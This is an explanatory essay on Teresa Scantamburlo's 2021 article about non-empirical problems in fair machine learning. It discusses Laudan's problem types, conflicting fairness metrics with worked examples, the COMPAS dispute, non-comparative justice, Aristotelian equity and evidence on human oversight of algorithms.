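# Teresa Scantamburlo's "Non-empirical problems in fair machine learning"

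## What is the article about, and what does it mean by a "non-empirical" problem?

*Non-empirical problems in fair machine learning* (2021), by Teresa Scantamburlo, is a philosophical article about fair machine learning, the research that tries to detect and reduce unjustified discrimination in decisions based on learned predictions. Lenders, employers and courts use such predictions when deciding who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Scantamburlo argues that researchers have put most of their effort into measuring discrimination and correcting it by technical means, and too little into asking whether the measurements and corrections are good answers. The article calls such questions conceptual, or "non-empirical", problems.

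*Ethics and Information Technology* accepted the article on 19 July 2021 and published it online, open access, on 5 August (volume 23, pages 703–712). Scantamburlo then worked at the European Centre for Living Technology at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, funded by AI4EU, a project of the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme.

Scantamburlo trained in philosophy before taking a doctorate in computer science at Ca' Foscari under Marcello Pelillo. The doctoral thesis, *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research* (2014), asked philosophical questions about a field that builds programs for finding regularities in data. Two years later, the two gave a tutorial at a European machine-learning conference, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (Pelillo and Scantamburlo, 2016). Pelillo taught the part on induction and scientific progress, and Scantamburlo taught the part on ethics,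 including privacy, fairness and accountability. Scantamburlo later worked at the University of Bristol, returned to Venice, and then moved to Trieste. Trieste Next's speaker profile, *Teresa Scantamburlo*, lists the current post as researcher in computer science at the University of Trieste, with the Generali Chair in Responsible and Sustainable AI. The university's staff page, *Scantamburlo, Teresa*, lists it as a fixed-term post in the Department of Mathematics, Informatics and Geosciences. This career has some bearing on the article, because the article's argument depends on who is inside a field and who is outside it, and Scantamburlo has been in both positions.

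### A hiring example

Suppose a firm receives thousands of job applications and wants a program to pick out the promising ones. It has records of earlier applicants' education, experience and test results, and of how each applicant turned out. A learning algorithm searches these records for a rule that predicts the outcome from an applicant's details, which are called features. The resulting rule is a classifier, a function that assigns each new applicant to a category such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". The target variable is what the classifier has to predict, such as whether the applicant will do well in the job. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, that should not affect the decision. Scantamburlo writes the classifier as Ŷ = f(X, Z), where X is the protected attribute, Z the legitimate features and Ŷ the prediction. Y is the true value of the target.

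Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, a chapter for readers without technical training, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain how the choice of threshold affects the errors a classifier makes. If the firm lowers the threshold, it interviews more people who turn out to be unsuitable (false positives), while raising it means turning away more people who would have done well (false negatives).

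Deleting X from the data does not solve the problem, since other features can carry the same information. Words such as "family" or "children" on a CV may indicate gender even without a gender column. The target can also cause problems. A firm that never recorded how its staff performed may use "did we hire this person?" as a stand-in, and then the classifier will reproduce the preferences of whoever did the hiring. The 2021 article is loose about the target, calling it a "successful job candidate" in one place and "being hired" in another, though these can be very different things.

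### Laudan's two kinds of problem

Researchers in fair machine learning treat the hiring case as a statistical question about how strongly the outcome depends on the protected attribute and how to weaken that dependence without ruining the predictions. To describe what this leaves out, Scantamburlo turns to the philosopher of science Larry Laudan (*Progress and Its Problems*, 1977). Laudan saw science, and intellectual work generally, as problem solving, and held that theories matter insofar as they solve problems adequately. Scantamburlo sees little difference here between a theory and an algorithm, since people propose both as acceptable solutions to a given problem.

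Empirical problems are the first-order questions of a discipline. In machine learning, these include how many examples a program needs before it can classify well, and what class of functions will generalise beyond the examples. Researchers perceive such problems through the concepts of their field, and may perceive a problem where there is none. In the doctoral thesis, Scantamburlo repeats Laudan's story of the Royal Society's early members, who believed sailors' tales of sea serpents and studied the serpents' properties as an empirical problem.

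Conceptual problems are higher-order questions about whether the solutions to empirical problems are adequate. Some arise within a theory, when its terms are ambiguous or its reasoning is circular. The article's example is Michael Faraday's model of electrical interaction, which relied on action at a distance, the notion Faraday meant to eliminate. Others arise when a theory conflicts with something outside it. Eighteenth-century Newtonians described the world in terms of bodies and forces, while philosophers of the time described it in terms of substances and their properties, and it was hard to say what substance could carry the sun's pull across 90 million miles of empty space. Darwin's theory of evolution conflicted with religious belief and with practices such as altruism and love. Better observations would not have resolved these difficulties.

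### Where the line runs

Scantamburlo distinguishes empirical from non-empirical problems by their "locus of intervention", meaning the position from which researchers solve a problem and judge the solution. Researchers who work within the field where the problem arose are doing empirical work, whether they use experiment or argument. "Empirical" therefore doesn't mean "based on data" here, and "non-empirical" doesn't mean "theoretical". For example, a mathematician may prove, without looking at any data, that two fairness metrics (formulas that measure how differently a system treats groups or individuals) cannot both hold. This solves an empirical problem, and Scantamburlo discusses such proofs as part of the empirical account of fairness. Whether either metric matches what a court means by discrimination is a non-empirical problem, because answering it requires judging the metrics from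 outside the field.

Non-empirical problems can be moral, but not all of them are. The circularity of Faraday's model, for example, was not a moral problem. Many of the article's questions concern justice, while others concern law (does a legal doctrine support each metric?) or communication (how do technical results enter public debate?). Scantamburlo also allows for informal reflection and for practical rules learned from repeated experience, neither of which belongs to an academic method.

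Laudan sorts questions by their subject, whereas the 2021 article sorts them by the position of the person who asks. In Laudan's definitions, which Scantamburlo quoted in 2014, an empirical problem is anything about the natural world that seems odd or in need of explanation, and a conceptual problem is about whether theories are well founded. The philosopher Paul Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, also reads Laudan's empirical problems as being about the world itself, and his conceptual problems as "nonempirical" ones that belong to a theory and could not exist without it.

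The two tests usually agree, but Faraday's circular model is an awkward case. A physicist can notice and repair a circular model without leaving physics, so by the test of location this would be empirical work, yet the article lists it as conceptual. The proof about fairness metrics raises the opposite difficulty. On Moser's account, a theory has a conceptual problem when it is inconsistent with another well-founded theory, and a proof that two attractive definitions of fairness exclude each other looks much like that. Scantamburlo's thesis had already widened "empirical" to include the problems that engineers and computer scientists shape during design.

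The argument still holds if we read the distinction a little more loosely than the phrase "locus of intervention" suggests. On this reading, a question is empirical if a field can answer it with its existing concepts and methods, and conceptual if it raises doubts about whether those answers are adequate. A computer scientist can therefore raise a conceptual problem while working within computer science. The proof is empirical in this sense, but the question of what anyone should do about the result is conceptual.

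### Does the argument need Laudan?

Scantamburlo adopts Laudan's distinction but leaves out most of the rest of his framework, saying that its goals go beyond the purpose of the article. The largest omission is his theory of progress. According to Moser, Laudan judges a theory's effectiveness by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of its conceptual problems and its anomalies (problems that a rival theory has solved and it has not). A research tradition, Laudan's term for a family of theories with shared assumptions, makes progress when its theories become more effective over time.

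The article leaves out Laudan's account of rationality and progress, so it avoids Moser's main objection. Moser argues that Laudan defines rationality through progress and progress through adequate solutions, but needs standards of rationality to decide which solutions are adequate. If that is circular, the circularity doesn't affect the distinction that the article uses between two kinds of problem.

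There is also a drawback. Scantamburlo says the debate has been "too focused" on empirical considerations, but the article gives no way to tell what the right balance would have been. Laudan's arithmetic is crude, but it would at least let one ask whether a new metric that catches one form of discrimination and introduces two new ambiguities has moved the field forward.

Much of the criticism could be made without Laudan. In *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, published two years before the article, Deng and Varzi (2019), a computer scientist and a philosopher at Columbia University, applied the philosophy of science to the same field without using Laudan. They start from the premise that fairness, like usefulness, depends on context. A chair, for example, is more useful when it is the last free seat at dinner than when it stands in a bare room. They use this premise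 to criticise three habits.

- Abstraction: programmers like modules that they can reuse anywhere, but a fairness constraint that suits hiring may be wrong for criminal justice, where a false positive can mean that someone stays in jail by mistake.
- Induction: an algorithm that prefers the simplest pattern in twenty years of sexist hiring records will settle on the hypothesis that women perform worse.
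- Measurement: somebody has to decide that an IQ test measures intelligence, and the system then treats the number as truth.

Scantamburlo agrees with much of this and cites others who were already working in the same direction. Andrew Selbst and colleagues had described the "traps" designers fall into when they ignore the social setting of a decision, and Hoda Heidari and colleagues had matched fairness metrics with ideas of equal opportunity from political philosophy.

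Laudan counted clashes between theories and worldviews as legitimate factors in the rational development of a science, while several philosophers and sociologists of science called them pseudo-problems or signs of irrationality. If he is right, the open conceptual problems of fair machine learning are the field's own, and an honest appraisal of the field has to include them. This gives Scantamburlo a reply to machine-learning researchers who grant that these questions exist but leave them to other disciplines, and it is probably the best reason for bringing Laudan in. The omitted theory would also have helped most here, because in Laudan's system conceptual problems matter to the appraisal by lowering a theory's score. Scantamburlo adopts his conclusion that they matter but leaves out the scoring.

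### The three questions and their forerunner

The article applies the distinction through three questions. The first is whether fairness can be engineered, meaning whether a formula can express such a complex notion without losing something important. The second is how people should decide which trade-offs are acceptable, either between fairness metrics or between fairness and accuracy. The third is whether algorithmic fairness can be fixed, meaning solved once and for all. Scantamburlo does not try to answer these questions and describes the discussion as an exercise for reflection.

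Scantamburlo calls the existing technical tools "essential" for dealing with discrimination in data and algorithms. She credits the researchers who built them with weakening the belief that algorithmic decisions are objective, making it possible to state exactly when a protected attribute directly or indirectly influences an outcome, and giving decision makers a way to compare compromises and set limits. Her complaint is that a long-standing social issue also became an attractive scientific puzzle that generated further puzzles, and that only people with technical training could follow the discussion, which left out policy makers and users.

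Scantamburlo had reached a version of this view by 2018. Her chapter with Charlesworth and Cristianini examines the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed with Cambridge University to support custody decisions. HART predicts whether a person under arrest will commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none within two years. It consists of 509 decision trees (chains of if-then rules), each with one vote, and its developers trained it on 104,000 custody events. On a separate set of records from 2013, it classified 62.8 per cent of cases correctly. Scantamburlo and colleagues calculate that random guessing in proportion to the actual frequencies of the outcomes would have been correct in 41 per cent of cases.

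Those figures answer a first-order question fairly well. The developers had also faced a different kind of question, namely how much worse it is to label a future serious offender "low risk" than to label a harmless person "high risk". They treated the first mistake as worse, and the finished model makes roughly two "cautious" errors for each "dangerous" one. Senior members of the police force helped decide how to weigh the errors before anyone built the model, and the chapter rightly treats this as a policy choice. The developers could not have worked out the correct ratio from custody records, however many they had.

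In the conclusion of their 2018 chapter, Scantamburlo and colleagues write that a purely algorithmic solution is unlikely to be enough, because many of the problems call for legal and cultural tools and because available metrics "cannot capture the entire spectrum of human values and principles". This point takes up one sentence in a chapter that deals equally with accuracy, transparency and privacy. The 2021 article makes it the main subject, and uses Laudan's distinction to explain why people would still have to judge whether a better metric measured the right thing.

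## Why can measurement not choose between definitions of fairness?

Several fairness metrics look reasonable, but a classifier usually cannot satisfy them all, so anyone who relies on metrics has to pick some and give up others. Scantamburlo argues that they cannot make this choice by measuring more.

### Three metrics and their formulas

The article presents three popular metrics for a yes-or-no decision. As in the hiring example, X is the protected attribute (here 1 for one group and 0 for the other), Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ is the prediction. P(A | B) is the probability of A among cases where B holds.

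- Statistical parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | X = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = 0). Both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. A firm would interview the same share of its female applicants as of its male ones.
- "Calibration": P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, X = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, X = 0). Among people with a positive prediction, the same share of each group is truly positive. The women and men whom the firm interviews would be equally likely to do well in the job.
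- Equalized odds and equality of opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, X = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, X = 0). Women and men who would do well in the job would be equally likely to get an interview.

Two of these names are imprecise. Others call the "calibration" formula predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reserves "calibration" for the condition that each score, say 7 out of 10, corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose that in both groups, people who score 7 have a 60% risk and people who score 9 have a 90% risk, and a court treats both scores as "high risk". If most high-risk people in the first group have a 7 and most in the second have a 9, the "high risk" label will be right more often for the second group.

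The article also uses the label "equalized odds" loosely. Its wording requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, but its formula covers only people who are truly positive, so it states only equality of opportunity. Equalized odds also needs an equation for people who are truly negative: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, X = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, X = 0). Without this equation, the article's formula does not conflict with predictive parity, as the example below shows.

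The article also describes fairness in general as making the outcome independent of the protected attribute, and measures this with mutual information, I(X, Y), which is zero exactly when P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y). If the prediction Ŷ replaces Y, zero mutual information is statistical parity. The general description therefore favours one of the three metrics, since the other two let groups receive positive predictions at different rates when their true outcomes differ.

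### A worked example

Suppose a firm uses a classifier to select from two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group, 50 would do well in the job (a base rate of 50%), and in the second, 20 would (20%). The classifier selects 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But its precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) is 80% in the first group and 50% in the second. The last column shows what happens if the firm raises the second group's precision to match the first.

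| | First group | Second group, equal error rates | Second group, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| True positives | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |

The adjustment achieves predictive parity and keeps equality of opportunity, so the article's second and third formulas, taken literally, both hold. But the second group's false positive rate falls to 5%, compared with 20% in the first group, so equalized odds fails. The selection rates also move further apart.

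Chouldechova gives the identity behind these numbers:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of truly positive people whom the classifier misses. The identity follows from counting. A group of n people contains pn(1 − FNR) true positives, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)n people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate. For the last column, that rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

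If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them. It differs whenever the base rates do, so the false positive rates must then differ too. The literature usually gives equal base rates and perfect prediction as the two exceptions, as *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) does. For the article's formula, prediction doesn't have to be quite perfect. A classifier that selected 80% of the good applicants in each group and no bad ones would have a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both. Its rejections would still be less reliable in the first group, where 50 of 60 would be right (83%), than in the second, where 80 of 84 would be right (95%).

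Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict for a different reason. A group's selection rate equals FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, in which case the prediction carries no information about the outcome. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) states the same condition. Perfect prediction does not resolve this conflict, because with base rates of 50% and 20%, a perfect classifier would select 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

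### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a positive prediction and gives these results (the first row follows from its counts):

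| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low-risk.

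ProPublica's critics judged COMPAS by what its scores predict. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued that psychological testing already has accepted standards for bias and that ProPublica had not applied them. In their analysis, police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low-risk category, 53% and 56% in the medium category, and 73% and 75% in the high category. They took this as evidence that the scores meant much the same for both groups. The company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, defended it on the ground of predictive parity. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the journalists' statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates.

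Chouldechova showed why the two sets of findings occur together: when predictive parity holds and base rates are unequal, there must be some imbalance in the error rates. By ProPublica's counts, to give white defendants the same false positive rate as Black defendants while keeping its precision for them at 59%, COMPAS would have had to flag practically all of the 966 white defendants who had a new arrest. To lower the Black false positive rate to the white level without changing its precision for Black defendants, it would have had to miss about 62% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 28%.

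Part of the dispute was empirical. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the journalists had built their dataset, which put the overall two-year recidivism rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting it changes the precision considerably but the error rates very little. Anyone can check such a correction against the records, but the records do not show whether precision or error rates should count for more.

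### From possible compromises to acceptable ones

Scantamburlo infers that the empirical approach can identify the best available compromises, but that "there is no mathematical answer" to which of them is acceptable. People have to decide whether to put accuracy or fairness first, and which metric suits the setting. To support this, she quotes the 2017 survey *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, in which Richard Berk and colleagues write that algorithms "are agnostic about what the target outcome for fairness should be". Berk and colleagues do not try to translate their formal definitions into philosophical or legal ones, partly, they say, because they lack the expertise. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

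Suppose the firm insists on statistical parity between the two groups of applicants and, improbably, knows exactly who would do well. If it interviews 50% of each group, it wastes 30 interviews on unsuitable people from the second group. If it interviews 20% of each, it turns away 30 suitable people from the first. At 35%, it makes 15 mistakes of each kind. The total is always 30, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these rates. They differ in who bears the mistakes, and in whether a mistake means a wasted interview or a lost chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites the general result that, when base rates differ, statistical parity forces a large error on at least one group.

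The old moral principle "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that it supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. If people are alike when they later behave alike, they should get the same scores, which favours equal error rates. If they are alike when they have the same score, they should be equally likely to reoffend, which favours predictive parity. Weerts and colleagues find a similar disagreement about what people deserve. Statistical parity assumes that the groups are equally deserving on average, whatever their true outcomes, while equalized odds assumes this only of people with the same true outcome.

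Scantamburlo uses the example of bail. A simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in jailing rates, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime. Scantamburlo argues that choosing between less crime and fewer people in jail "does not fit the layout of an optimization problem", because how much weight to give mass incarceration depends on the quality of prisoners' lives, the purposes of punishment and the prospects of rehabilitation.

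The example is good, but it also supports the other side. If the simulation is right, both options are better than what the judges were doing, so measurement rules out the existing practice. It can't show which of the two to adopt, but ruling out a bad practice is a large part of what a policy maker would want from it.

### How far do the conflicts bind?

One objection is that even if mathematics cannot choose between metrics, facts might narrow the choice so far that little is left to argue about. An impossibility theorem rules out exact equality, which nobody running a court or a bank needs. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports a study of 18 real datasets that found many models satisfying the supposedly incompatible metrics to within small disparities. Where such models exist, Scantamburlo's question is still reasonable but much less urgent than the theorems suggest. Her article does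 not discuss how large the conflicts are in practice.

How much this helps depends on the base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the best achievable combinations of fairness and predictive power and finds that the trade-off worsens as the base rates move apart. In the worked example, letting the second group's false positive rate drop from 20% to 15% raises its precision from 50% to 57%, still far short of 80%. Somebody also has to decide how much disparity is acceptable. The same paper proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a classifier as fair, so adding more metrics will not remove the need for judgement.

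Researchers also disagree about how to understand the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, insist that it is a fact about the world, however one frames the problem. They rely on a proof by Menon and Williamson, which Scantamburlo also cites, that a binary classifier can maximise both only if the protected attribute and the target are independent. They conclude that machine learning is least useful where group disparities are largest. I think they are right about the constraint, but it applies to accuracy in predicting the recorded target. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests more accurately may predict conduct less accurately.

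Another response is to change the base rates. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* proposes adjusting the data towards an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no influence on the outcome. Making the base rates equal removes the conflict between metrics, but people first have to agree that a classifier should be fair by the standards of this imagined world. Equalising the data can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which researchers resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

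How much accuracy to give up also depends on the use. Scantamburlo suggests that a loss might be acceptable in detecting fraud but intolerable in diagnosing cancer. Chouldechova calculates the harm from unequal error rates under a simple sentencing rule, in which everyone labelled high-risk gets a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra penalty of ten months, the difference is about two months per person. The same difference in error rates may do no harm where a high-risk label brings support instead of punishment.

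### More than two classes

The conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds is partly a product of yes-or-no decisions. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (November 2026), Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues prove that the two can hold together when there are more than two classes, even with unequal base rates and informative predictions.

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into good, middling and poor risks. The true shares are 50%, 20% and 30% in one group, and 30%, 40% and 30% in the other. A classifier identifies every poor risk but cannot tell good from middling, so it randomly labels half of the remaining applicants good and half middling. Both groups then receive the three labels in the proportions 35%, 35% and 30%, and applicants in the same true class have the same chance of each label whichever group they belong to. The classifier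 cannot make the one distinction on which the groups differ, but it is still useful because it identifies the poor risks. A yes-or-no decision involves only one distinction, so a classifier that cannot make it has no predictive value.

Let M be the matrix of probabilities P(Ŷ = j | Y = y) for k classes. For each group, take the vector of differences between its class shares and those of the whole population. In general, the two metrics can coexist exactly when M maps every such vector to zero and has a rank between 2 and k − 1. Grazioso and colleagues call this "exceedingly rare" in practice, because nothing makes a classifier's errors cancel out the differences between groups. They also prove that equalized odds still conflicts with a version of predictive parity that covers every prediction, so the result does not resolve the COMPAS dispute.

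Their experiments show that the size of a disparity depends on how an auditor groups the outcomes. In a census dataset that they split into three classes by income and education, the rates at which women and men received a given prediction differed by up to 32 percentage points. Comparing only the low-income, low-education class with the other two combined gave a gap of 5 points. An auditor who ran all three such comparisons and kept the largest gap would also have found the 32-point difference, but one who ran a single comparison could have missed it.

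### Are some metrics simply wrong?

Philosophers have also tried to narrow the choice by arguing that some metrics do not measure fairness at all. In *Just Machines*, Castro imagines a program that offers free, optional anger-management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. More men than women reoffend violently, so an accurate but imperfect program will wrongly flag more harmless men. The false positive rates are unequal, but nobody has much to complain about. A bail program could equalise these rates by applying a lower threshold for "high risk" to women. It would then satisfy the metric by jailing some women to make up for the behaviour of men, which seems plainly unfair.

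Castro argues that calibration also fails as a definition of fairness. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for crimes that both commit equally often, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often Black defendants offend. Correcting the score for this difference in policing would make it fairer, but it would then violate calibration as measured by arrests. Castro concludes that the metrics are useful warning signs of unfairness but do not define it.

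If these arguments succeed, the choice is narrower than the article implies. But they rely on moral judgements about cases, which is conceptual work in Scantamburlo's terms, and they have not produced agreement. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Castro and Hedden accept the same theorems, and more data from Broward County would not show which of them is right.

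## What does a purely technical approach leave out, and what does Scantamburlo propose instead?

Choosing between fairness metrics is harder because each metric captures only part of what people mean by fairness. Scantamburlo accepts that researchers can test and measure fairness, but points out that a formal definition includes only the elements that are useful for the investigation.

The article's three metrics suit decisions that give a benefit to some people and refuse it to others. Scantamburlo writes that machine-learning researchers tend to concentrate on the harms of such decisions, called harms of allocation, and ignore harms of representation, in which a system portrays a group in a degrading or prejudiced way. She cites work by Solon Barocas and colleagues on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from search engines. Safiya Noble found that searches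 for terms like "Black girls" returned largely pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to bring up a result about an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names.

A search engine does not accept or reject anyone in these cases, so there are no selection rates or error rates to equalise. A company could still use a measurement like Sweeney's 25% to check whether its results were improving. But equal treatment would not be enough, because if searches for white girls returned just as much pornography, the disparity would disappear and Black girls would be no better off.

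### Comparative and non-comparative justice

The three metrics are also comparative, since they compare how a system treats one group with how it treats another. In *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman contrasts this with a non-comparative view, on which discrimination means failing to treat someone as they are entitled to be treated.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, illustrate the difference with a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts. If parole is the positive decision, the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in every group, so statistical parity and equalized odds hold. Predictive parity can't be assessed because nobody gets a positive decision. The defendants can still complain that the judge ignored the legally relevant facts and kept some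 of them in prison without good reason.

Kenneth Simons, in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* (2016), denies that discrimination can be non-comparative, because the word refers by definition to unjustified distinctions between people. In *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, Hellman replies that Simons confuses how people notice a wrong with what makes it wrong. If a rule fixes the sentence for an offence at five years, an offender who gets eight may notice the mistake only on hearing that somebody else got five. But the sentence is wrong because it breaks the rule, whatever other offenders received. This is true even if legislators adopted the rule to make sentences more equal.

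Scantamburlo thinks non-comparative justice is "hardly applicable" to algorithmic decisions. To apply it, people need to know which criteria are relevant to a decision, but the best-performing models learn their criteria from masses of examples without making them explicit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes four non-comparative complaints about algorithms: that they are inaccurate, that they judge individuals by generalisations about groups, that they make decisions a human should make, and that people cannot understand the results. Suppose several borrowers named Jamila happen to have defaulted in a bank's records, and a program learns to mark down the name. A new applicant called Jamila who would repay the loan can object without knowing how the bank treated anyone else. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that such an arbitrary rule is not a moral problem in itself, but can become one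 when all lenders use the same program and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere.

Some non-comparative standards can be put into a formula. A court could require a program to flag no more than 5% of the people who would not reoffend, and check this without dividing anyone into groups. Somebody would have to justify the 5%, and anyone wrongly flagged within that limit would still have a complaint. Scantamburlo is right that hidden criteria make it hard to tell whether a program judged a particular person on relevant grounds. But that is a reason to suspect opaque models of non-comparative injustice, and the suspicion makes sense only if the concept applies to them.

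### A remedy that rewards long hair

Even a metric based on a legal doctrine may fail to do what the law intended. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice harms members of a protected group. Some researchers have tried to avoid both by letting an algorithm use the protected attribute while it learns but not when it classifies new people. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), show how this approach can fail.

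In their hiring example, an employer has always hired based on experience, and women have on average less experience and longer hair than men. An algorithm that can't use gender can still bring the hiring rates closer together by giving credit for long hair. Suppose the employer used to require ten years' experience. The new rule requires eleven points, with one point for each year and two for long hair. A long-haired man with nine years' experience is now hired, while a short-haired woman with ten years is rejected. The hiring rates may be more equal, but the rule treats people of the same gender differently because of their hair length, which has nothing to do with the work.

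The employer could instead set a lower threshold for women, which would at least help the women closest to being hired, but would openly treat applicants differently by gender. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in European terms: one way to avoid indirect discrimination is to give the disadvantaged group more favourable conditions, but this double standard is direct discrimination. Lawmakers have to decide which remedy to allow.

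Scantamburlo recommends borrowing terms from quantitative social science to find mismatches between a formula and its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, which nobody can measure directly, from its operationalisation, the observable data that stand in for it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) applies this to an employer who measures "employee quality" by average salary over the last three years. If other firms have underpaid women, the employer will rate those women as worse workers.

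A similar mistake happened in healthcare. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) cites a program that used the expected cost of treating patients as a proxy for their need for care. African American patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. Fairness is also a construct, and each metric is one way to operationalise it. Jacobs and Wallach's terms help people see what a metric assumes, but people still have to argue about whether the assumption is a good one.

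### The leaden rule and the garden hose

Scantamburlo wants people to make these choices through deliberation, which takes time and involves governments, judges, citizens and correctional agencies, each with a different view of the problem. Participants need moral and social skills as well as technical ones. Scantamburlo contrasts this with the usual idea of rationality in artificial intelligence, in which an agent maximises expected utility. The paper's alternative is practical wisdom, an idea from ancient philosophy that means the ability to judge well in particular circumstances. The virtues that support it include prudence, which involves foresight and attention to long-term goals, and equity.

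Aristotle thought equity corrects the law where it "falls short because of its universality". Laws state general rules, but in human affairs such rules are true only for the most part. He compared equitable judgement to the lead ruler that masons used on Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of a stone. Scantamburlo takes a modern example from Shiner's *Aristotle's Theory of Equity* (1994). A man whose house is on fire takes a neighbour's garden hose without permission. A court that applied the law against stealing mechanically would convict him unjustly.

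A classifier can make the same mistake. If a risk score counts previous arrests for theft, the man with the hose gets as many points as a burglar unless somebody recorded the fire. The developers could add fires to the data, but there will always be other exceptions they did not foresee.

Equity does not let officials do whatever seems right to them. Shiner distinguishes it from judicial discretion, which supposedly operates where the law has a gap or supports conflicting answers. In the hose case the law is clear, and the judge has to decide whether the case is a legitimate exception to it. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, disputes the common view that Aristotle's equity permits judges to depart from legal principle, arguing that this view conflicts with other things Aristotle says.

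Equity fits only part of the problem Scantamburlo applies it to. It adapts a general rule to a single case, whereas choosing a metric means setting a general rule for thousands of cases. Scantamburlo suggests that equity's flexibility would help people decide how much accuracy to give up in different uses of machine learning, but that decision is closer to a legislator's work than a judge's, so prudence seems the more useful virtue here.

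### Do people correct algorithms well?

When an official adjusts an algorithm's decision to a particular case, the result is often no better than the original decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably.

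One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Studies have found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations can make it worse by leading people to trust wrong recommendations.

People also override good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Alex Albright's similar finding that judges were more likely to impose cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation when the defendant was Black. Discretion can therefore bring back the bias an algorithm was supposed to reduce. But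 staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of its errors.

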